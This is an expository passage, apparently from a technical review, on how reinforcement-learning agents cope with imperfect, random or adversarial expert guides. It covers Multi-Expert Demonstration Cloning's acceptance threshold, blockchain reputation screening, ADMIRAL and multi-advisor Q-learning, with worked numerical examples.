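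Both bad experts show a genuine outcome of the best action with probability ε. The rest of the time, the "mistaken" expert picks one of the other actions at random, while the "adversarial" expert shows an outcome that fits a false world, chosen so that a learner who believes in it will take a very poor action in the real one.

At worst, the mistaken expert did not help the learner. As ε increased, the learner's regret per step still went to zero, but more slowly than with a perfect expert. With the adversarial expert, regret was higher than with no expert information when ε was low, but the learner again reached zero regret when ε was high enough.

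A smaller example shows where the difference comes from. Suppose there are two worlds and each outcome is either red or blue. The best action gives red 80% of the time in the true world and 20% of the time in the false one. Each red outcome therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the true world by 4, and each blue outcome divides them by 4. Let ε be 0.4:

| Expert | What it shows when it is not genuine | Red in 100 outcomes | Odds after 100 outcomes |
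|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken | Red half the time | 62 | 4²⁴ to 1 for the true world |
| Adversarial | Red 20% of the time | 44 | 4¹², or about 17 million, to 1 for the false world |

The mistaken expert's errors support both worlds equally, so even a few genuine outcomes shift the learner toward the true one. When ε is 0, its outcomes carry no information and the learner learns nothing from them. The adversarial expert's errors all support the same false world, and they outweigh the genuine outcomes whenever ε is below 0.5. More data then makes the learner more certain of the wrong answer, a state that Jarne Ornia and colleagues call "confidently wrong".

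A learner that carries out a guide's suggestions is partly protected from this, because it sees which action led to which reward, while the bandit learner has to guess. The result applies more directly to learners that watch a guide or build beliefs from its records.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues also propose a rule for when to trust the expert. The learner no longer assumes that the expert is right. It keeps beliefs about how often the expert takes each action, and updates them together with its beliefs about the world. At each step it can learn from one outcome, either its own or the expert's. It chooses the source with the larger expected information gain:

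I(A*; D) = H(A*) − H(A* | D)

Here A* is the best action, D is the new outcome, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The gain is how much the outcome should reduce the learner's uncertainty about the best action. An expert that might have taken any action usually offers little gain, so the learner turns to its own experience.

One test of the rule used an expert that took the best action half the time and a random action otherwise. In worlds where the expert's outcomes could be informative, a learner that trusted the expert fully had high and lasting regret, while the learner with the trust rule came to rely on its own outcomes. However, the rule assumes that the expert has a fixed policy and cannot fabricate outcomes. A strategic guide would break the first assumption, and the adversarial expert in the earlier experiment breaks the second by showing outcomes from a false world.

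Ignoring a bad expert can also waste information. In *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026), a learner trains on several experts' judgements of which behaviour is better. When one expert consistently preferred the worse behaviour, the method assigned it negative trust and reversed its judgements. When the expert did this only 25% or 50% of the time, its trust ended near zero or slightly positive. Mixing in good judgements made the expert harder to exploit, although the learner still found the right solution in all 200 runs.

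### Learning beside imperfect experts

In early experiments on social learning, Ndousse and colleagues studied experts that were merely imperfect. Novices shared an environment with these trained agents and could watch them, but the experts did not suggest actions, and each agent received only its own reward.

In the main task, agents visit three identical-looking goals in a hidden order. The first goal visited always gives +1, each further correct goal gives +1, and each wrong one gives -1.5. After the first goal, a novice that guesses between the other two loses 0.25 on average, so it has a reason to stop. All the agents that trained alone stopped there, with a return of 1, as did all the novices that trained with ordinary PPO beside experts.

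Novices succeeded when they also had to predict what they would see next, which gave them something to learn from an expert even in episodes without a reward. With near-optimal experts, novices outperformed the experts by the end of most training runs. They had learned to wait while an expert took the penalties for finding the order, and then to follow. With imperfect experts, novices still did better than agents trained alone, but they surpassed the experts in only one of five runs. Five runs are too few for a precise estimate, especially since some novices reached expert level and others learned almost nothing.

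In another test, novices shared a new maze with experts and two agents that moved at random. The novices still outperformed the comparison methods, but they could choose whom to follow. A learner cannot do that while it is carrying out a random guide's suggestions.

Good experts could also harm learning. After about 500,000 episodes, one novice that always trained beside them had come to depend on them, and its solo performance declined. When 75% of its episodes were solo instead, the novice kept its ability to work alone and still used experts when they were present.

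Lee, Jaques and colleagues (2021), in *Joint Attention for Multi-Agent Coordination and Social Learning*, later found that novices with a different network design could learn faster beside an expert even without the prediction task. An extra reward for attending to the same things as the other agents sped up their learning further. This would also reward novices for attending to whatever a bad agent attends to. Lee and colleagues suggest rewarding novices for matching the median agent's attention instead, so that they do not lose reward for ignoring an outlier.

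### How one bad guide affects the whole team

In a team with a joint reward, a guide that misleads one agent lowers every agent's reward. The size of the drop depends on the task. Suppose three robots each find the source independently with probability 0.5, and a guide makes one of them useless. If one robot is enough to complete the search, the team's success rate falls from 87.5% to 75%. If all three have to succeed, it falls from 12.5% to zero. The other robots then learn from a weaker signal, as in the five-agent example, and may reduce the probability of correct moves.

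*Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes this as punishment for a teammate's miscoordination. In its firefighting game, independent learners mostly found the better joint policy when they could see each other before the decisive choice. A second layout, where each had to make the same irrevocable choice without seeing the others, was harder. Seeing a misguided teammate may therefore limit the damage, because the others can respond to what it does.

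The damage can also outlast the guide. *Multiagent Soft Q-Learning* (2018) describes relative overgeneralization, in which agents settle on a worse joint solution because each agent's part in it works better when its teammates act arbitrarily. *Mitigating Relative Over-Generalization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) illustrates this with two agents that receive +3 if both choose action A and −6 if only one does. If they receive 0 when neither chooses A, an agent expects less reward from A than from the alternatives whenever the other agent chooses A less than 40% of the time.

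Suppose both agents choose A half the time. Each does better with A, so they should learn to coordinate on it. Now suppose a guide controls the second agent in 30% of episodes and never suggests A, so the second agent chooses A only 35% of the time. The first agent's average reward is −2.85 for A and −2.10 for the alternatives, so it learns to choose A less often. The second agent then has less reason to choose A in the episodes it controls, and both end up with 0 instead of 3.

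Removing the guide does not fix this, because an agent that tries A alone still gets −6. Timing also matters. If both agents already chose A whenever they acted without the guide, the guide would have to control more than 60% of the second agent's episodes to make A look worse to the first agent.

The effect also depends on whether the guide controls one agent or the whole team. When both agents choose A half the time, a guide for one of them reverses the first agent's preference if the expert rate exceeds 0.2. If the guide controls both agents in the same episodes, as in the method of Alagha and colleagues, the rate must exceed one third, because neither agent then receives the penalty of −6 for choosing A beside a misguided teammate.

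Teammates can also adapt too closely to an agent that follows a bad guide. *Negotiated Reasoning* (2023) notes that agents often overfit to one another's exploratory behaviour, and a guide changes that behaviour. In the cooperative tasks of *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?* (2018), agents that had always trained with the same partners could not cooperate with a new one, and training with an ensemble of policies did not solve the problem. If a guide keeps sending one of three robots north, the other two may learn to search only the south. Once the guide is gone, the first robot may head south as well, leaving the north unsearched until the team adapts again.

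## Carrying out suggestions and learning from the reward: Multi-Expert Demonstration Cloning

To limit a bad guide's influence, Alagha and colleagues let guides suggest actions in only a small share of episodes, and a robot carries out a suggestion only if its own policy already gives that action some probability. The robots then learn from the rewards they receive. *Multiagent Deep Reinforcement Learning With Demonstration Cloning for Target Localization* (2023) describes an earlier version of the method, which used expert demonstrations so that a sparse reward could replace a shaped one. Multi-Expert Demonstration Cloning works with several guides at once and adds a system for users to share trained models. The journal version, *Blockchain-Assisted Demonstration Cloning for Multiagent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), was published ten months before the January 2025 posting.

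### One training episode, step by step

1. **Draw.** Before the episode, the program draws a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is below the expert rate R_E, which is 0.1 in the experiments, the episode is guided. Otherwise the robots act on their own policy.
2. **Choice of guide.** A roulette wheel picks one of the available guides. Each guide's chance is proportional to a similarity score, R_S, which is higher the closer the guide's training environment is to the learners' own.
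3. **Ranking.** The guide receives a robot's observation and returns a score for every action.
4. **Removal.** The program looks up the probability that the robot's own policy gives each action. Where this is below the acceptance threshold Q, which is 0.05 in the experiments, it sets the guide's score to zero.
5. **Action.** The robot carries out the action with the highest remaining score.
6. **Update.** The program stores the observation, action and reward. After every 4,000 steps, PPO makes 20 passes over the stored experience and updates the policy and the critic. It treats guided and unguided steps alike.

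The paper's prose and pseudocode differ on the second step. In the prose, the wheel is spun once per guided episode to choose a guide, but in the pseudocode it is spun again for every robot at every step. This changes what a misleading guide can do. Suppose one guide in five misleads, all five have the same score, and the source lies 20 steps to the east. With one guide per episode, the misleading guide ruins a fifth of the guided episodes. If the wheel is spun at every step, a robot that follows every suggestion moves east in 80% of its steps and west in 20%, so it still arrives after about 33 steps. But if three of the five guides mislead, spinning at every step makes the robot drift west and every guided episode fails, while with one guide per episode two in five would still succeed.

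Frequent switching can also make good advice fail. Fachantidis and colleagues point out that a teacher's action values are correct only if the student keeps following the teacher's policy. If one guide would lead a robot around the north side of a wall and another around the south side, either route works, but a robot that alternates between them stays in front of the wall. The threshold can cause the same problem with a single guide by removing one turn from the middle of a detour.

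### What the threshold lets through

Take five actions and Q = 0.1:

| Learner's own probabilities | Actions that pass | What the guide can decide |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | All five | Everything |
| 0.5, 0.25, 0.15, 0.06, 0.04 | The first three | Which of three actions to take |
| 0.96, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | The first | Nothing |

A new policy's probabilities are close to those in the first row, so the threshold gives almost no protection early in training. In the second row, if the worst action has a probability of 0.04, a misleading guide can no longer make the robot take it, but the guide can still choose the worst of the three actions that pass. Once the learner gives one action a probability above 1 − Q, which is 0.95 with the experiments' Q of 0.05, no other action can reach the threshold. Guided episodes then differ from unguided ones only in that the robot always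 takes its most probable action instead of sampling.

The guide's influence therefore fades without a schedule and separately in each situation. However, the threshold depends on the learner's confidence, not on whether the learner is right. A learner with 0.96 confidence in a bad action rejects good suggestions as well as bad ones. If a misleading guide helps establish a habit early, a good guide in the same pool can't correct it later.

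The threshold also checks each action only on its own. Under a uniform policy over eight directions, each direction has a probability of 0.125 and passes easily. A guide can therefore send a robot east 20 times in a row, which the robot's own policy would do about once in 10¹⁸ attempts. This is the main benefit of a good guide, because the robot reaches places it would never find alone. A bad guide can keep the robot away from those places in the same way.

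Alagha and colleagues describe the choice of Q as a balance between rejecting most suggestions and making PPO unstable.

### When no action passes

A threshold that is too high can remove every action, which is worse than rejecting good advice. With n actions, the most probable one has a probability of at least 1/n, so a threshold below 1/n always leaves at least one action. A threshold above 1/n leaves none if the policy is uniform. For example, a uniform policy over five actions gives each a probability of 0.2. With a threshold of Q = 0.25, the pseudocode sets all five scores to zero and then takes the argmax, the action with the highest score. Common implementations break the tie by returning the first action in the list.

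Every guide then becomes a constant-action guide. If the first action is "north", all the robots drive north throughout every guided episode, whether the guide is expert or malicious. This continues until the learner's own policy gives some action a probability of at least 0.25. In a resilience test with this setting, all guides would appear equally harmless at the start, because none of their suggestions would reach the robots. The search task has eight directions, so its limit is 0.125, and the value of 0.05 used in the experiments avoids this problem.

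The same fallback can occur at a low threshold if a guide gives a positive score to only one action. Once the learner's probability for that action drops below Q, every score is zero and the robot takes the first action in the list, even if its own policy makes that first action very unlikely. A constant-action guide would naturally produce such scores. Alagha and colleagues do not say how their faulty guides rank the remaining directions, so it is unclear whether this happened in their tests.

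Setting the scores of removed actions to zero also assumes that the other scores are positive. If a model returns −1 for every action that passes, a removed action is chosen because its score of 0 is higher. The maker of a misleading guide could use this to bypass the threshold. A simple fix is to set removed scores to minus infinity and let the robot sample from its own policy when no actions are left. The actual program may already do something like this, since pseudocode often omits such details.

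### The experiments

The main experiments use the search task. Training lasts 20 million steps, and after every 40,000 steps the researchers test the latest policy for 4,000 steps, with each robot taking its most probable action.

| Test | Task | Guides | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-experts | Three robots, two or three walls | One-robot models trained with no walls, with three walls, or both | No guide | Faster and better learning |
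| Faulty guides | Three robots, two walls | Five random, five constant-action, five malicious or five good models | No guide | At worst, about the same as no guide |
| Other methods | Three robots, two or three walls | Six models from other users | Weight averaging, imitation, shaped reward | Clearly better than averaging, better than imitation, slightly better than the shaped reward |
| Faulty users | Three robots, two walls | Three of eight users have faulty models | Weight averaging, imitation | Faster and better learning |
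| Other tasks | Three agents on a 10 by 10 grid | Six models, in tests with and without three faulty ones | Weight averaging, imitation | Faster and better learning |

In the first test, neither semi-expert had ever had a teammate, but both helped, especially early in training. The one trained with three walls helped more than the one trained in an open area.

The second test is the main evidence for resilience. Each run used five guides of one type, so the roulette wheel could not reduce the harm by choosing a better one. Alagha and colleagues conclude that guides in their method either help or do no harm.

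The shaped reward in the third test rewarded the robots for moving closer to the source. It measured distance with breadth-first search, which finds the shortest route around walls, because straight-line distance can be misleading when a wall is in the way. By the end of training, the robots with this reward performed about as well as the guided team but took twice the computing time.

In the fourth test, weight averaging was more exposed to faulty users than the guided team was. Three of the eight users were faulty, so they made up 37.5% of the contributors to every average. In the guided team, six users supplied the guides. Even if all three faulty users were among them, with equal scores their models would get half of the guided episodes, or 5% of all episodes. This difference could explain most of the guided team's advantage.

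The last test used two tasks with more frequent rewards. In fleet coordination, three vehicles take eight customers to their destinations, with a small reward for each pick-up, a large one when every customer has arrived, and a small penalty for each step. In maze cleaning, the agents earn a reward for every spot they clean and receive a penalty for time. A bad suggestion in the maze lowers the reward almost immediately, so the reward should correct a guide more easily in these tasks than in the search task. The test compared the method only with averaging and imitation. It did better than both under bad guidance, but the test doesn't show whether it did as well as having no guide.

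### What limited the harm

The claim that guides do no harm therefore depends on the second test, which used one team size, one number of walls and one expert rate. Alagha and colleagues present the results as curves, without final figures, the number of runs or the variation between them, so small effects would be hard to see. By the estimate in the previous section, training with a guide that never succeeds should need about 11% more episodes at this expert rate. For a result that takes 10 million steps without a guide, when most episodes still run to full length, the delay would be about 1.1 million steps, or 28 of the 500 test points on the curve. Chance differences between two runs could easily hide a delay of that size.

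The researchers attribute the result mainly to the small share of guided episodes, but also to the robots' learning from genuine rewards. They did not vary R_E or Q, or remove the threshold, so we cannot tell from the test whether the lack of visible harm came from having few guided episodes, rejecting suggestions, or correction by the reward. They also did not test a guide that behaves well only at first, or one that targets particular places, as in the corridor example.

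Following a semi-expert at every step can prevent an agent from learning, even when the semi-expert is not malicious and its advice would help if followed less often. *Introspective Action Advising for Interpretable Transfer Learning* (Campbell, Guo and colleagues, 2023) describes a single-agent experiment in which a teacher learned to cross four connected rooms without doors. The student had to fetch a key first because its version had a locked door. When the student followed the teacher's advice at every step, an expert rate of 1, it learned no meaningful policy in 500,000 steps, although it received genuine rewards throughout. When the probability of advice from the same teacher decayed over time, the student's reward ended 48% above that of an agent without a teacher.

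### When the reward fails to correct a bad suggestion

The reward can correct a bad action only if the harm shows up in the action's estimated advantage. In the search team, this estimate adds up the prediction errors δ that follow the action:

A = δ₀ + 0.94 × δ₁ + 0.94² × δ₂ + …

The factor is 0.9405, which is the discount of 0.99 times a second setting of 0.95. Suppose a misleading guide sends a robot west, from a situation worth 0.60 to one worth 0.55. If the critic estimates these values correctly, δ₀ is 0.99 × 0.55 − 0.60, or about −0.06. The harm is therefore visible immediately, before the episode ends, and the update makes the move less likely.

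Early in training, the critic hasn't learned these values. If it predicts 0 everywhere, the learner learns nothing from a failed episode, as in the previous section. If the robot finds the source 30 steps later, the move west gets an advantage of 0.9405³⁰, or about +0.16, even though it delayed the find. Moves east lead to the source more often and sooner, but this is apparent only from comparing many episodes.

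One wrong step also has little effect on the outcome. Affinita, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Expert Guidance for Efficient On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, had an expert and an untrained learner take turns in simulated control tasks and measured how clearly the rewards showed which was better. With single-step turns, the difference was close to zero or even favored the learner, because the result of an action depends mostly on the actions that follow. For a fixed amount of training data, turns of about 75 to 300 steps gave the clearest comparison. An episode of the search task has at most 100 steps, so a guide that gives bad advice throughout should visibly affect the reward, but one that interferes at a few important steps may not.

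The joint reward further weakens the correction. Each robot applies the threshold to its own policy, so two robots may follow a guide west while the third rejects the suggestion and finds the source. All three receive the reward, and the two that went west get a positive advantage for moves that contributed nothing. Without a guide, this accidental credit would go to all kinds of moves and largely cancel out over many episodes, but in guided episodes it repeatedly goes to the moves the guide suggests.

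### Actions that the learner did not choose

This lack of cancellation follows from how policy-gradient methods such as PPO work. Suppose the critic's prediction is too low by an amount c, so that every action seems better than it is by c. For a standard policy network, the average effect of this error on the score behind an action's probability is

c × (how often the action occurs in the data − its probability under the policy)

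If the learner chooses all its own actions, the two frequencies are equal and the error has no effect on average. Suppose instead that the learner would choose each of five actions with probability 0.2, and a guide always suggests the same one. At an expert rate of 0.1, the suggested action makes up 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28 of the data. This is 0.08 more than the learner's own probability of choosing it, so the error pushes the policy towards that action whether or not it is good.

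The push can outweigh a suggested action's real disadvantage. Suppose the suggested action has a true advantage of −0.04 and the other four have +0.01 each. At an expert rate of 0.1, the update favours the bad action if the critic's estimate is more than 0.13 too low. At an expert rate of 0.5, an error of 0.05 is enough. An estimate that is too high pushes the policy away from suggested actions, even those from a good guide. Many PPO implementations subtract the batch's average advantage, which removes an error common to all situations but not one that affects only some of them.

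Researchers have dealt with this mismatch in several ways. *The Actor-Advisor* (2019), which describes ordinary policy gradient as incompatible with external advice, computes the gradient for a mixture of the learner's policy and the advice. Campbell and colleagues multiply the loss for each advised action by the ratio of the student's probability for that action to the teacher's. The method of Alagha and colleagues has no such correction. If the guide always picks its highest-scoring action, the correct weight for a guided step is the learner's probability for that action, but the method uses a weight of 1. A suggestion that just passes a threshold of 0.05 therefore gets 20 times the correct weight. The threshold Q limits this excess weight but does not remove it.

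The third option is to leave guided steps out of the policy update. Affinita and colleagues show that the exact gradient excludes these steps when guide and learner take turns at random, because the guide's choices don't depend on the learner's network. The learner still benefits from starting its own turns in better places.

But leaving these steps out also removes much of what the learner could gain from a good guide. Affinita and colleagues added an imitation term for guided steps, and without it their learners made no progress on the simulated humanoid tasks. *Selective Agent Guidance via Entropy* also excludes guided steps, and without imitation its learners did very badly even with a rule-based teacher, with success in a card-matching task falling from 0.663 to 0.000. Multi-Expert Demonstration Cloning avoids both problems by updating on guided steps as if the learner had chosen them.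 This lets a sparse reward directly reinforce a good guide's moves, but it also causes the errors described above.

The results with a random teacher show that the exclusion alone does not protect the learner either. In *Selective Agent Guidance via Entropy*, PPO without guidance reached 0.945 in a small navigation task with lava, while training with a random teacher gave 0.000. A rule-based teacher without imitation also gave 0.000, so handing over control whenever the learner was uncertain may have been harmful in itself, apart from any effect of imitating random actions. The method has no fixed expert rate, and a new policy is uncertain almost everywhere, so a random teacher can take a large share of the early steps. These figures are averages of three runs of 100,000 steps, far shorter than the search team's runs.

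### Screening guides before training

Alagha and colleagues also try to keep bad guides out of the pool. Users share their models through a consortium blockchain, a record maintained jointly by a group of organizations. Smart contracts, which are programs on the blockchain, register users and models, collect reviews and allocate guides. A user who uploads a model receives an identifier for the file and records it on the blockchain with a description of the training environment, such as the number of robots and walls.

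A user who wants guides pays a fee and sets a minimum reputation for models and for their owners. The contract removes models below these limits and ranks the rest by a quality score:

quality = owner's reputation × model's reputation / D

D measures how much the declared training environment differs from the requester's. It is the weighted sum of the differences in each feature, with equal weights unless the requester changes them. The contract allocates the highest-ranked models, and the same score later determines each guide's chance of being chosen by roulette-wheel selection.

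For a team of three robots with two walls, the six shared models in the experiments would have these chances if all reputations were equal:

| Declared training environment | D | Chance on the wheel |
|---|---|---|
| One robot, no walls | 2 | 7% |
| Three robots, no walls | 1 | 13% |
| Two robots, one wall | 1 | 13% |
| Two robots, two walls | 0.5 | 27% |
| Two robots, three walls | 1 | 13% |
| Three robots, one wall | 0.5 | 27% |

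These numbers don't measure honesty. A malicious model that trained in exactly the right environment deserves a high similarity score, and it is also the model best able to mislead. The owner supplies the description, and the contracts don't check it. If the owner of the first model falsely declares three robots and one wall, the model's chance rises from 7% to 22%.

Declaring an exact match is even more effective. D is then 0, so the formula would divide by zero, and a programmer would probably add a small constant to prevent this. With a constant of 0.01, the false model would get about 94% of the guided episodes. The expert rate, R_E, still limits it to just under a tenth of all episodes, so a low R_E protects the team even when the screening fails.

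Reputation should expose such a model over time, but it is based on little information at first. New users start at 0.5. If a new model also starts at 0.5, the product of the two is 0.25, compared with 0.81 for an established owner and model at 0.9 each. The new model is therefore at a disadvantage by a factor of about 3.2, but falsely reducing D from 2 to 0.5 more than offsets this by giving it an advantage by a factor of 4.

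A model's reputation is then the sum of its reviews divided by the number of times the contract has allocated it. Missing reviews therefore count as zeros, so a model allocated to ten users has a reputation of 0.8 if eight give it the top mark of 1 and the other two send no review. Honest reviewers also have difficulty judging each guide, because someone who trains one team with six guides sees a single learning curve, which does not show which guide helped.

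Reviews can be dishonest too. An owner with several accounts could request their own model from another one, get much of the fee back, and review the model favourably. An owner with a bad reputation could register again to reset it to 0.5. Alagha and colleagues rule out both by assuming that each user has one address. This assumption is more plausible on a consortium blockchain, where the members can control who joins, than on a public one.

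*SkyChain Intelligence* (2026), a design for aircraft that process computing tasks for one another, rates each participant by combining two reputation scores, one that reacts quickly to recent feedback and one that changes slowly. If a participant completes 100 tasks successfully and then fails three, a plain average falls only to 0.97, while a score that moves halfway towards each new result falls to 0.125. The slow score prevents a few good results from quickly restoring the reputation of a participant with a long bad record.

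A contract could also test the model itself. Kurtulmus (2018), in *Trustless Machine Learning Contracts*, proposed contracts that pay for a trained model only after the blockchain has evaluated it on a given data set. A guide could be tested similarly by running trial episodes in the requester's environment. This would catch false descriptions, random and constant-action guides, and any malicious guide that always suggests the opposite direction, because they would all search badly. It would need far more computation than the present contracts, which only store records and calculate scores. Alagha and colleagues found that their contracts use little computation, but they did not test whether the screening keeps a faulty model out.

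## Learning during training which guide to trust

In Multi-Expert Demonstration Cloning, a guide's chance of selection depends on its declared training environment and its reputation before the run. A guide that fails in every episode keeps the same chance until training ends. Other methods estimate a guide's quality from the results of following it, and reduce the influence of guides that appear to be bad, which is called down-weighting. However, the learner has to follow a bad guide for a while before there is enough evidence to down-weight it.

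### Measuring one guide before training

*Multi-Agent Advisor Q-Learning* presents a pair of algorithms under the name ADMIRAL, one for learning with a guide and one for evaluating it. In the learning algorithm, each agent takes a random action with probability ε, follows the guide with probability ε′, and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimated return. Both probabilities decline linearly. After each step, the agent updates its estimate for the joint action a that the agents took in state s:

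new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × (r + γ × Q(s′, a′))

Here r is the reward, s′ and a′ are the next state and joint action, γ is the discount factor, and α is the learning rate, which sets how far the estimate moves. The formula is the same whether or not the guide suggested the action, so the algorithm doesn't evaluate the guide and only reduces its influence on a fixed schedule.

The evaluation algorithm can set the starting value of ε′ in a separate phase before training. Its update is almost the same, but it replaces Q(s′, a′) with the value of the next state if all agents followed the guide from there on. The designer then compares the total reward from this phase with two reference points:

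starting ε′ = (reward with this guide − reward with a random guide) / (highest possible reward − reward with a random guide)

In one test, two agents had to coordinate to reach a goal in a small grid maze with pitfalls. Allowing for random exploration, the highest possible reward over 2,000 episodes was 3,800.

| Guide | Total reward | Formula | ε′ after rounding up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 3,560 | 0.92 | 1 |
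| Second | 1,700 | 0.27 | 0.3 |
| Third | 1,030 | 0.03 | 0.1 |
| Random | 930 | 0 | 0 |

The formula would give a negative number to a misleading guide that scores below the random one, so a designer would presumably set that guide's influence to zero. A weak guide still gets some influence, which can help learners. In Pommerman, a board game in which players try to eliminate one another with bombs, one weak guide won fewer than half of its evaluation games. The formula gave it an influence of 0.3, and learners that started at that level did considerably better than learners without a guide.

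In Pommerman, the evaluation took 100,000 games per guide, as many as the training run that followed. It would take less computation to trust guides that give consistent advice, as CHAT, an earlier single-agent method, does. *Multi-Agent Advisor Q-Learning* argues against this because a good guide may have to vary its advice as opponents adapt. Relying on consistency is also a poor safeguard against bad guides, since a guide that always recommends the same action is perfectly consistent.

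### What the convergence results guarantee

The learning algorithm comes with a proof that its estimates converge to the values of a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no agent can gain by deviating alone. The proof has four conditions:

- The agents try every action in every state infinitely often, and rewards stay within fixed limits.
- The learning rates add up to infinity, but their squares add up to a finite number. A rate of 1/n on the nth update satisfies this.
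- The agents keep exploring, but in the limit they always choose the action they value most. The guide's influence therefore falls to zero.
- In every state, the equilibrium is either the best outcome for all agents or a saddle point, at which an agent would gain if the others deviated.

The theorem sets no condition on the guide, so it covers misleading guides too. But it holds because the guide's influence disappears, and it also applies to learners that never had a guide. It gives no limit on how long recovery takes. In Pommerman, recovery from a random guide was slow in the two-player version and took longer in the version with two teams of two.

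The fourth condition is also strict. In the earlier example, two agents receive +3 if both choose action A, −6 if only one does and 0 if neither does. Neither agent choosing A is a second equilibrium, which is neither the best outcome nor a saddle point. A bad guide could leave a team there, and the theorem does not guarantee that the team will get out. The paper reports that its algorithms converge in practice even when this condition fails, as earlier work also found.

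The first two conditions apply to the evaluation algorithm. The guide may adapt at first, but its advice for each state must eventually become fixed. The estimates then converge to within a bounded distance of the equilibrium values, and the distance depends on the guide.

### Valuing several guides in each state

ADMIRAL's ε′ is a single number for all states, but a guide may be good in only some of them. The paper gives the example of a fire simulator that firefighters use, which does badly in extreme downslope winds. Lowering ε′ so that agents use fewer of its bad predictions would also make them use fewer of its good ones.

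The same four researchers addressed this in a method for several guides. Subramanian, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *Learning from Multiple Independent Advisors in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, give each learner two tables. One holds the estimated return of each action, as in ordinary Q-learning. The other holds a value for each guide in each state, and the learner updates it after following that guide:

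new value of guide in s = old value in s + α × (r + γ × value of the same guide in s′ − old value in s)

The values in both tables also depend on what the other agents are doing. The learner consults the table of guides with a probability that declines to zero, and otherwise consults its own table of actions.

The formula matters most when rewards come late. In a small example, an agent has to move right twice to reach a goal worth +1, and moving down from either square ends the attempt with −1. A good guide always suggests right. A bad one suggests right or down with equal probability. After five steps, in which the bad guide gave one wrong suggestion, on the second square, the values are:

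| Method | Good guide, first square | Bad guide, first square | Good guide, second square | Bad guide, second square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier single-agent method | 0.0171 | 0.0171 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| New method | 0.0171 | 0.0072 | 0.1 | −0.01 |

The earlier method values a guide by the action it suggests now, assuming that the learner follows its own policy afterwards. Both guides suggested moving right on the first square, so they get the same value there. The new method assumes that the learner keeps following the guide, so the mistake on the second square also lowers the bad guide's value on the first.

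This has a disadvantage when guides are specialists. Suppose one guide knows the way to a door but is useless beyond it, and another is useless before the door but knows the way from the door to the goal. A learner that follows only one guide almost never reaches the goal, so both guides have a value near zero before the door. A learner that switched guides at the door would succeed, but the table doesn't show this. The earlier method would eventually credit the first guide, because that method's values allow for a change of policy after the next step.

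### Voting among guides

Early in training, the values say little about which guide is best. Subramanian and colleagues therefore let guides that suggest the same action support one another:

vote for an action = highest value among its guides + (sum of its other guides' values) / (visits to this state)

Suppose a guide with a value of 0.6 suggests east, and three guides with values of 0.4 each suggest west. On the first visit, west scores 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2, so the learner goes west. On the tenth visit, west scores only 0.4 + 0.08 = 0.48, so the learner follows the guide with the highest value and goes east.

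The vote protects against random guides because they rarely agree with other guides, but it protects less against misleading ones. If three guides all suggest the opposite of the right direction, they always agree with one another and can outvote two good guides until the values reflect which guides are better.

Negative values also cause a problem. If two guides with values of −0.4 suggest west and one with −0.6 suggests east, west gets a total of −0.8 on the first visit and ranks below east, although more guides suggest it and each of them has a better value. In Pommerman, where a loss gives −1, this could happen often while the learner is still weak.

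### Tests with weak and random guides

The main tests of the two-table method used four guides each, and the researchers ran each test 30 times. In Pommerman, the learners trained for 50,000 games and then played 1,000 without guides.

| Task | Guides | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pommerman, one against one | One with all the necessary skills, two with some, one random | Better than the other methods; ahead of the best guide, but not by a statistically significant margin |
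| Pommerman, one against one | Three with some skills, one random; even together, they lack some of the necessary skills | Better than the other methods and the best guide |
| Pommerman, one against one | Four specialists that gave more or less random advice outside their own skill | Better than the other methods and the average guide |
| Pommerman, two against two | One with all the necessary skills, two with some, one random | Better than the other methods and the average guide, but not the best guide |
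| Pursuit, eight agents chasing 30 targets | Four models from different stages of training | Better than the other methods |

Subramanian and colleagues also counted how often learners followed each guide in the three Pommerman tests that included a random guide. Learners using the two-table method followed the best guide more often, and the random guide less often, than learners using ADMIRAL or the earlier single-agent method. ADMIRAL was easy to beat in this comparison because it could not learn which guide was bad. It was designed for one guide, so the researchers had it choose among suggestions at random, weighted by how many guides made each suggestion.

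The Pursuit test most closely resembles a team with pretrained guides, because its guides were neural networks already trained on the same task for 500 to 2,000 episodes. The learners did better with each guide the researchers added, although some of the differences were not statistically significant. Each new guide was better than the previous ones, so the test doesn't show what happens when someone adds a worse guide to a good pool.

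The worst guide in both these tests and ADMIRAL's was random, and neither paper tested a misleading one. The two-table method's convergence proof has much the same conditions as ADMIRAL's and also relies on the guides' influence ending. Subramanian and colleagues also give bounds on training time. Bad guides affect these bounds through the covering time, which is the number of steps the agents need to try every joint action in every state. A guide that keeps the team in one corner of the area increases the covering time. If the learning rate falls with the 0.75th power of the number of tries, doubling the covering time multiplies one term of the bound by about 16.

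### Choosing an adviser as a bandit problem

*Peer Learning* (Derstroff, Cerrato and colleagues, 2023) studies agents that advise one another while they are all still learning. Each agent trains in its own copy of the same single-agent task. At every step, each peer suggests an action, and the agent follows one of these suggestions or takes the action it chose itself.

They treat this choice as a multi-armed bandit problem in which each peer is an arm. The peers improve at different speeds, so the value of their advice keeps changing and recent results should count for more. The learner therefore has to explore its peers as well as its actions. A peer that gave bad advice earlier may now be the best one, and the learner can only find out by trying its advice again.

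The method combines three measures of a peer's worth:

- **The critic's estimate.** The learner uses its own estimated return for the suggested action. This judges the advice but not the adviser, and early in training it may reject an expert's advice because the estimates are still poor.
- **A trust value.** Each learner keeps a running score for each peer, based on what happened after it followed that peer's advice.
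- **A shared leaderboard.** The whole group keeps one score per peer and updates it from everyone's experience, so a learner can avoid a bad peer that it has hardly tried itself.

The update for a trust value is

new trust = (1 − α) × old trust + α × (r + γ × Q(s′, own next action))

where Q is the learner's own estimate. The leaderboard uses the same formula with results from all learners. In the experiments α was 0.99. If the program follows the formula as written, each update keeps only 1% of the old trust value, so the score is little more than the latest result. That makes it quick to react but very noisy.

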